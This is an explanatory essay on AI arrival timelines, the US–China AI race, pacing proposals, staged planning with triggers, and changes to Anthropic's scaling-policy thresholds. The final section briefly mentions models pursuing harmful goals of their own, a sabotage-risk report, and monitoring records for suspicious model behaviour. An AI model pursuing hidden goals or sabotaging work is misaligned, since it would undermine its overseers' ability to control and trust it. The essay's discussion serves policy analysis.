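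AI's results in mathematics since then partly support Nesov, because AI solved problems that people had posed but couldn't solve. But those problems had precise statements and checkable answers. Much of agent foundations still lacks both, and researchers may not be able to trust the AI that does the work. One commenter on Nesov's post concluded that if AI help is coming soon, the priority is to develop ways to verify an approach before handing it over. A theorist who expects AI that can do research by 2028 would therefore probably do better to spend 2027 turning vague questions into checkable ones than trying to answer them.

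## Is the AI competition between the United States and China a sprint or a marathon?

Governments are as unsure as researchers and funders about when transformative AI will arrive, but they also have to think about rivals. A country that prepares for the wrong date could fall behind one that guessed better, or start a race when no other country was racing.

### Webster's three camps

In August 2025 Webster, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, divided Americans who work on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters expect human-level AI (AGI) soon, and think the first country to build it will gain a lasting and perhaps permanent advantage. He puts Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk in this camp, along with some security experts such as Ben Buchanan, a technology adviser in the Biden White House. Marathoners expect AI to improve one industry after another. They don't expect AGI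 before 2030, and think it may never arrive. This camp includes many China specialists, such as Kyle Chan, Elsa Kania and Jordan Schneider. Skeptics, such as Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus, think AGI is decades away if it comes at all, and compare the AI boom to the dot-com bubble.

| | Sprinters | Marathoners | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Put AGI ahead of every other long-term security investment | Judge each use of AI separately and control costs | Fund AI only where the benefit is clear, and buy more ships and missiles |
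| Chips | Hoard them for training new models and keep them from China | Use them mostly to run existing models, in smaller data centres near the users | Avoid building more capacity than anyone needs |
| Energy | Build every kind of power plant as fast as possible | Solar, batteries and gas now, advanced nuclear and geothermal later | Avoid inefficient new plants |
| Alliances | Strict chip embargoes, then lasting leverage from AGI | Long partnerships, especially with India | Doubt allied chip controls, since China may waste its money on AI |

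Webster advised the United States to follow the marathoners for now and stay ready to sprint. If it sprinted and AGI did not come, it could lose hundreds of billions of dollars while China strengthened its industries. If it followed the skeptics and they were wrong, it would have to accept Chinese dominance or spend even more to catch up. But if the United States began with a marathon, it could still speed up later, and it could prepare in the meantime, for example by laying the groundwork for an enormous data centre.

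But companies also set the pace. Webster put federal spending on AI research at $3.3 billion for 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about 200 times as much, mostly on data centres. American companies are already sprinting, whatever the government decides. The government mainly controls which chips they may export, how fast they can get electricity and what safety rules they must follow.

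### The case for a marathon

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) recommends preparing for a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. It argues that American security officials are wrongly preparing for a sprint to a single AGI system, which one country will win within a few years. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, also used the marathon metaphor and expected the greatest long-term benefits to go to countries that turn inventions into widespread use, even if their models are not the most advanced.

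A country with worse AI could gain more from it if its companies use it more widely. Suppose one country's AI halves the cost of any task it does, but companies use it for only 10% of the economy's work. A rival's AI cuts costs by only 30%, but companies there use it for 40% of the work. The first country saves 5% of its total costs and the second saves 12%. Even if the first country's AI cut the cost of those tasks to zero, the country would save only 10%.

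The example assumes that better AI does not spread faster. That seems reasonable for a tool that companies must reorganise their work around, but less so for an AI that could learn a job as a new employee does. The diffusion argument is therefore strongest if AI stays well short of AGI for a long time.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), defines the prize as the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that handles accidents well has an advantage over one that only moves fast.

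Kahl and Mitre count five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They think the United States may have a narrow lead in the race for AGI but is much weaker in the others.

| Race | American weakness | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
| To innovate, up to AGI | Chinese models are only months behind, and American labs are vulnerable to theft | Secure power, chips and talent; enforce export controls; improve security |
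| To use AI in defence and intelligence | Slow purchasing and no early access to new models | Develop applications jointly with AI companies |
| To use AI throughout the economy | China leads in industrial robots, and job losses could cause unrest | Subsidise AI in industry; retrain workers |
| To supply the world's AI infrastructure | American companies concentrate on wealthy countries | Help to finance data centres and cloud access in poorer ones |
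| To the bottom on safety, which both countries should avoid | Competition tempts both to cut corners | Rehearse crises; cooperate narrowly with China |

China's policies look more like preparation for a marathon. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and do not aim to build AGI. Robotics is a priority in the latest five-year plan and a target for a new $138 billion state investment fund. Chinese companies also give away most of their best models, which has made the models popular with programmers abroad.

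The spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Chinese companies have less capital and fewer advanced chips, so their lower spending is weak evidence of what they would do if they could afford more. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, also by Chan, mentions two business leaders who do talk about AGI, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu.

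### The case for a sprint

The best argument for a sprint is that if AI can automate AI research, the first country to do so might turn a small lead into a lasting one. This argument does not depend on what China wants. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea became popular among American officials after ChatGPT appeared. They came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a "decisive strategic advantage".

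Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind an American one, and research becomes ten times as fast once a lab has automated it. By the time the Chinese lab automates its research, the American lab has spent six months at the faster pace, so it is five years of ordinary progress ahead. If research only becomes twice as fast, the gap is one year of ordinary progress. In both cases the Chinese lab is still six months behind on the calendar, and it will stay six months behind if the two labs then move at the same pace. The lead is decisive only if the American side can do something irreversible within those six months.

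The delay would grow if the American lab also had more computing power. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, a country with nine times the computing power and the same number of human researchers would progress about 2.7 times as fast. Once AI does all the research, more computing power also means more researchers, and the country would progress nine times as fast. Parrack (2026) makes a similar argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* and puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one.

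This treats each country as a single lab. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing while the United States could not. If three American companies each had a third of their country's computing, each would have only three times as much computing as a pooled Chinese project. Each would progress 1.6 times as fast as that project if both used human researchers, and three times as fast if both used automated ones.

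In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that any lead in AI would last, because knowledge spreads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and revealed little about how it worked. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Competitors only needed to know that the approach worked to see where to put their effort. Leads in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips have lasted for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and practical know-how that are much harder to copy. Arbel and Tokson also expect self-improving AI to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

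The example of o1 is less reassuring when a company keeps its best models to itself, as Anthropic has recently done with some of its models. Competitors can't study a model they don't know exists, although spies might still steal it.

Arbel and Tokson also object that a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival, crippling its research or threatening it with annihilation. Many of China's nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might not be able to disable them. A government that thought its rival was about to gain such power might also attack first. These are good reasons to doubt that winning the sprint would make the United States safe, but not to doubt that a large lead is possible.

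### What 2026 has changed

Webster's advice relied on his judgment that AGI was unlikely in the near term, and that judgment now looks much weaker. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer for the same reason. AI has therefore begun to speed up its own development, which is the central mechanism of the sprint case, but a doubling is at the modest end of the example above and adds only half a year to the lead.

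Estimates of computing power also favour the sprinters. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a study for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia, its American counterpart, will make about 6 million. Each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030 because export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China.

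In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on its buildings, then calculated how much heat these could remove and how many chips the site could therefore run. They estimated that it has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

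| Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|
| AI computing made in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | About 25 times |
| Colossus 2 against Huawei's site at Horinger | About 14 times |
| Whole countries, according to Parrack | About 9 times |
| Whole countries, according to Dan Wang | About 7 times |
| Quality of the best models, according to Wang | 6 to 9 months |

The gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, because Nvidia sells chips around the world and China has other chipmakers besides Huawei. According to Chan, Chinese designers supplied about 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, and Huawei accounted for roughly half of that. Chinese labs also use smuggled chips and data centres abroad.

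The last two rows come from Wang's November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, and are the best recent evidence for the marathon view. If seven times the computing power gives American companies a lead of only six to nine months, Chinese companies must be good at making up for their disadvantage, whether by copying or by inventing. That may become harder, because export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, have put Chinese labs under pressure. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

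Evidence about China's aims is mixed. Its main plan for AI does not mention AGI, but the five-year plan published in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording too cautious to commit China to any particular approach. Chan reports that Chinese labs are working on AI that can program and carry out long tasks as an agent, the skills it would need to automate AI research. American companies have also documented large distillation campaigns by Chinese labs. All this suggests that Chinese companies want models as good as the best American ones, but it is weaker evidence that their government is planning a sprint.

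A stronger sign would be a government effort to pool the country's computing, but Transformer found none. Webster warned that China might be pursuing AGI in secret. However, Cottier and Bye searched widely for large Chinese data centres and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. A secret project would therefore probably have to be small by American standards, spread across many sites, or located abroad.

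Those who see the competition as a sprint now have better evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but still little evidence that China is sprinting against the United States. Those who see it as a marathon were largely right about Chinese policy and probably too confident that AGI would not come by 2030. The evidence has weakened the skeptics' long timelines the most, but their warning about a bubble could still prove correct, since companies can build too many data centres even for a technology that works.

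The arrival date also changes the value of export controls. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the long term by forcing it to do without American technology. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, while Huawei is still four years behind, the controls will have helped the United States when it mattered most. If it arrives in 2045, they may have helped create a stronger competitor. Electricity is a safer investment because both countries need it in either case. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it added as much capacity as the entire American grid has.

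### How racing and agreements move the date

The two countries' choices also affect when transformative AI arrives. If American companies build faster because they fear China, Chinese leaders may see a threat and speed up too. AI then arrives earlier than if neither had been afraid. Officials can therefore start a race by wrongly believing they are already in one. Arbel and Tokson compare this escalation to the security dilemma in international relations, in which one state's defensive measures look like aggression to another.

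The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described a similar trap in July 2026. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked for tools to pace AI together rather than for an immediate slowdown. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) counted the signatures on the day of publication, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

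Amodei, one of Webster's sprinters, has since become the most prominent advocate of going slower. In September he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

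- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test these models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
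- The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

One form of speed limit would require companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine the limits with tighter controls on chips, Chinese access to foreign data centres, and distillation.

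David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. His objection fits his earlier view, reported by Kahl and Mitre, that the United States will have won if 80% of the world uses American AI technology. Someone who sees the contest that way will worry about any rule that slows adoption.

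Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, and Anthropic could benefit from rules that kept competitors out. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, so they would not cover most of the small models Sacks mentioned unless Congress defined "frontier" very broadly. The waiting period would also hurt the leading companies most, because they would be holding back the most capable models.

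Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop, and says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

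Häggström optimistically assumes that once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, it will need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. The table shows how much different waiting periods would delay that point. The delays would add up in full if all research stopped during each wait, but researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would have doubled their pace, a 14-day wait sets them back only seven days, and if it would have made them 30% faster, the wait sets them back about three.

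| Wait per generation | All research stops | New model doubles the pace | New model adds 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 42 days | 19 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 180 days | 83 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 125 days |

Anthropic's 14 days would therefore delay the critical point by weeks, and certainly by less than three months. The longer waits that Amodei recommends for everyone would probably delay it by three to nine months, less than the extra year or two he hopes for. Waiting periods help most when each new model is a big improvement, which is also when a slowdown would be most useful.

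A nine-month delay would also erase the American lead that Wang describes if Chinese labs kept their present pace. Parrack thinks the United States could still accept a slowdown, because its main advantage is computing power rather than a few months of research. Chinese labs might slow down too, because they learn partly from American models. But this argument depends on export controls continuing to work. An agreement with China would be safer, and the two governments have taken a first step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes concentrating on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI instead of racing or slowing down.

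None of this has changed the law yet. American labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, but by the start of December VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen of Columbia University, whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. So a binding American limit seems unlikely to have much effect before 2028.

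A possible one-year delay would change forecasts that assume no slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project's, less than it might seem. Suppose such a forecast gives a 55% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2028. A one-year delay would cut the second figure to 55%, but if the delay has a 20% chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 55%, or 71%. If the delay had a 50% chance of happening, the overall chance would still be 65%. Governments would have to agree on a delay of several years to move the date by much, and nobody in power has proposed one.

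## Which plans hold up whether AI arrives early or late?

No plan is best for every arrival date, but some do fairly well for all of them. Many of these start at a sustainable pace and accelerate when particular evidence appears, which is roughly what Webster advised the United States to do. They depend on planners noticing the evidence in time and being able to change course without losing much.

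### Three ways to choose

Suppose a research group has to choose a plan now. The table below uses invented numbers to compare its options. Each payoff is how much good a plan does if AI arrives in a given period, so it already includes leverage. The staged plan starts like the marathon but keeps some people and money in reserve, and it switches to a sprint if agreed warning signs appear.

| Plan | Before 2029 | 2029–2036 | Later | Expected value at 30, 30 and 40% | Expected value at 60, 20 and 20% | Worst regret |
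|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 9 |
| Marathon | 2 | 7 | 10 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 8 |
| Staged | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 3 |

One way to choose is to compare expected values, weighting each payoff by the chance of that arrival period. If the chances are 30%, 30% and 40%, the marathon has an expected value of 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.7, and the staged plan ties with it. If they are 60%, 20% and 20%, the staged plan ties with the sprint instead.

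Another way is to choose the plan whose worst regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan for that date would have achieved. If AI arrives before 2029, the marathon scores 2 points when a sprint would have scored 10, so its regret is 8. The staged plan's regret is never more than 3. This method needs no probabilities, which helps a board whose members can't agree on a forecast, but it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one.

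Choosing the plan with the smallest worst regret can also give odd results. Suppose someone proposes a desperate gamble that earns 18 points if AI arrives before 2029 and nothing if it arrives later. The staged plan's worst regret rises to 11 while the sprint's stays at 9, so the group should switch from the staged plan to the sprint, even though it would not choose the gamble itself, which has a worst regret of 10.

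The third approach is to put off part of the choice between a sprint and a marathon. The group picks a first step now and decides in advance what evidence would change the next one. This is the staged plan in the table, and its payoffs assume that the approach works well.

### What it costs to stay flexible

Flexibility usually makes a plan somewhat less effective, because people held in reserve do less of other work and somebody has to watch for the signs. If this lowers the staged plan's score by one point at every arrival date, its expected value falls below the marathon's under the first set of probabilities and below the sprint's under the second, though it is still best for some forecasts in between. If the reduction is more than about 1.2 points, the staged plan doesn't have the highest expected value under any set of probabilities. But it still has the smallest worst-case regret of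 the three plans until the reduction reaches 5 points.

The group might also miss the signs, in which case the staged plan remains a marathon and scores 2 points instead of 7 if AI comes early. If the group misses them half the time, the plan's expected value under the first set of probabilities falls from 6.7 to just under 6, and its worst regret rises to 8, the same as the marathon's.

A large field can instead have half its people sprint and half run a marathon, which doesn't require warning signs. If payoffs are proportional to the number of people, the field earns 6, 5 or 5.5 points. Its worst regret is 4.5, lower than that of a staged plan that loses more than 1.5 points by staying flexible. One person can't split up this way, so flexibility matters more to individuals and small groups.

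### Preparations that help at any date

Sarma and colleagues similarly advise governments to start with investments that are useful in every scenario, such as technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track progress, and forums for international coordination. This advice reflects their view that the recent move towards earlier forecasts is a real signal that deserves contingency plans, but not proof that AGI is close. They also advise against waiting for experts to agree, since they may not do so until AGI has arrived or clearly failed to.

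Other policies need different timing. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI has been shown to do, even if no one is selling it yet, and would plan for the earlier plausible arrival dates. They would support research and infrastructure steadily, whatever the forecast. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but governments need to start preparing before then because passing laws and building the systems to deliver that help takes years.

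Sarma and colleagues accept part of an argument often made for early preparation, that too little could be catastrophic while too much only wastes some money. But they warn that it can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. Rules that come too early can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research they prevent.

Their most important warning is that under the shortest credible timelines, many of these preparations "may not mature in time". They recommend starting immediately and favouring actions that people can finish quickly. Suppose a government begins building a testing institute in January 2027. If the institute takes three years to build, the invented forecast from the opening section gives a 28% chance that AI arrives before it is ready. If a smaller version can open within a year, the chance falls to 6%. A good compromise may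 be to open the small version first and expand it later.

### Whether planners can ignore forecasts

In 2025 some campaigners for a pause in AI development argued that people should focus much less on timelines. They thought the risk was already high enough to act on, and that a pause would help whether AI was two years away or twenty. They argued that a plan is probably too fragile if every new forecast changes it. They had also seen people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turned out worse.

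The invented forecast shows how much good that mistake can lose. Suppose a project would do 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028 and 4 in 2029, and a year's work counts only if AI has not arrived by the end of that year. The project's expected value over the three years is 5.5 units. Someone who gives it up and spends six months looking for another would need to find one that does 2.7 units a year from its first day to match that.

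The payoff table also supports ignoring small revisions to the forecast. If the staged plan does require few resources, it keeps the highest expected value as the group's forecast moves from the first set of probabilities to the second. Even Kokotajlo's move from 28% to more than 50% for arrival by January 2029 falls almost entirely within this range.

But planners can't ignore forecasts completely. One reply to the campaigners was that people do plan too much around a single median year, but should use the whole distribution instead of giving up on dates. The date can affect even how to campaign for a pause. A binding American law is unlikely to have much effect before 2028, so a campaigner who expects AI in 2027 should probably pressure the companies directly, while one who expects it in 2035 has time to build a mass movement. Forecasts have also persuaded people outside the field, including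 some in government, to take AI seriously.

Genewein and colleagues also doubt that a median is very useful when the uncertainty is this wide. They recommend tracking how far AI has automated AI research, which they consider a fairly modest step with potentially large benefits.

### How to write a trigger

A staged plan needs triggers, which are decisions made in advance about what to do if something happens. A usable trigger specifies a measurable event, a threshold, the decision that follows and who makes it. It also has to leave enough time to carry out the decision.

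Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners reconsider a late forecast: AI completing without human help software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The first may already have happened, since Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. Whether that counts depends on how much people guided the AI, and on whether "several weeks" refers to the AI's time or a person's.

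Sarma and colleagues also advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and many tests designed to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They argue that thresholds are hard to define in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee, so indicators should only prompt a reassessment. This avoids bad automatic responses, but it postpones the debate over what to do until people have the least time for it. Planners could instead commit in advance to modest first steps and decide on the more demanding ones later.

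Here is how a group of 20 safety researchers might write a trigger.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | An independent evaluator estimates how fast a leading company's AI is improving, compared with 2024–2025 |
| Threshold | A central estimate of at least 2.2 times as fast |
| Decision | The director moves 12 researchers to testing the newest models and releases half of the reserve fund |
| Lead time | Ten months: three to get the estimate, one to decide and six to retrain people |
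| Missing evidence | If no new estimate appears by June 2027, the group acts as if the company had passed the threshold |
| Standing down | The group returns to its normal pace after two estimates in a row below 1.5 |

The threshold follows from the lead time. Suppose the group needs ten months to prepare, must be ready by the time progress is four times as fast as before, and expects the speed-up to double every year. In ten months the speed-up grows by a factor of about 1.8, so the group must begin when it reaches 4/1.8, or about 2.2. A threshold of 3 would leave only five months.

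If the speed-up doubles every six months instead, the group would have to start preparing when the speed-up reaches about 1.3. METR estimates that Anthropic's is already about 2, so the group would be late and would need a faster way to prepare.

METR's estimate is also so uncertain that one reading near the threshold could easily mislead the group. How much evidence the group should require depends on which mistake would be worse. In the payoff table, running a marathon when AI comes early loses 8 points, and sprinting when it comes late loses 9. Since these losses are nearly equal, acting on the central estimate is reasonable. A group that could easily reverse a sprint should act on weaker evidence.

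### What became of Anthropic's triggers

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic was the first AI company to publish triggers of this kind and that 11 others have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 listed levels of AI ability and the safeguards each one required. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls this a "binary trigger".

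One of the triggers worked fairly well. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, mainly to stop people from using its models to help make chemical or biological weapons. In a later review, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had pushed staff to develop better filters for dangerous content. The company could also put these safeguards in place without help from its competitors.

The evidence was less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Anthropic introduced the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had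 a weak case for asking other companies to do the same.

Testing on schedule was a smaller problem. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months so its teams would not have to rush. The three-day delay hardly mattered, but a longer interval makes it easier to miss a change when progress is speeding up.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example of a threshold that moved. It originally applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that it was becoming "increasingly difficult"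 to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and dropped both the required explanation and the implied promise to pause.

Anthropic argued that a company which paused alone would fall behind less careful competitors. It also admitted that the old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer honesty about these limits to promises the company wouldn't keep. They add that a footnote had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. Anthropic had also just published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, which covered some of what the old trigger would have required.

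Others felt misled. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had moved the threshold to avoid crossing it, and the timing doesn't prove that it did. That uncertainty is a good reason to forbid changes to a threshold while a model is close to it.

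The new threshold was also hard to assess. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show it. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. Ten weeks later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

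Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found this announcement in a stock market filing of 10 November. Anthropic based the announcement on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is done. The company had also acknowledged noticing a past acceleration only after it happened.

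A trigger based on expectations takes effect sooner but is harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and the forecasts METR saw remain secret. Outsiders could at least debate whether past progress had crossed the threshold. METR could not rule out that Anthropic had crossed it by July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 9 November, the day before the filing, Mowshowitz quoted Ajeya Cotra's view that the company seemed to have crossed it already.

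Anthropic now has to do much less than pause when the threshold is crossed. It has to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, such as keeping central records of important AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. These goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met at least one. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards, almost three months early.

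Anthropic then went further than its trigger required. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company delayed training its next model because of safety and security concerns. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps are therefore better evidence of the judgment of Anthropic's leaders in November than of the trigger's strength.

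A smaller organisation can avoid some of these problems by asking an outsider to decide whether it has crossed a threshold, and by choosing a response it can sustain on its own. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could sustain alone and dropped its promise to pause, which it could not keep without others' cooperation.
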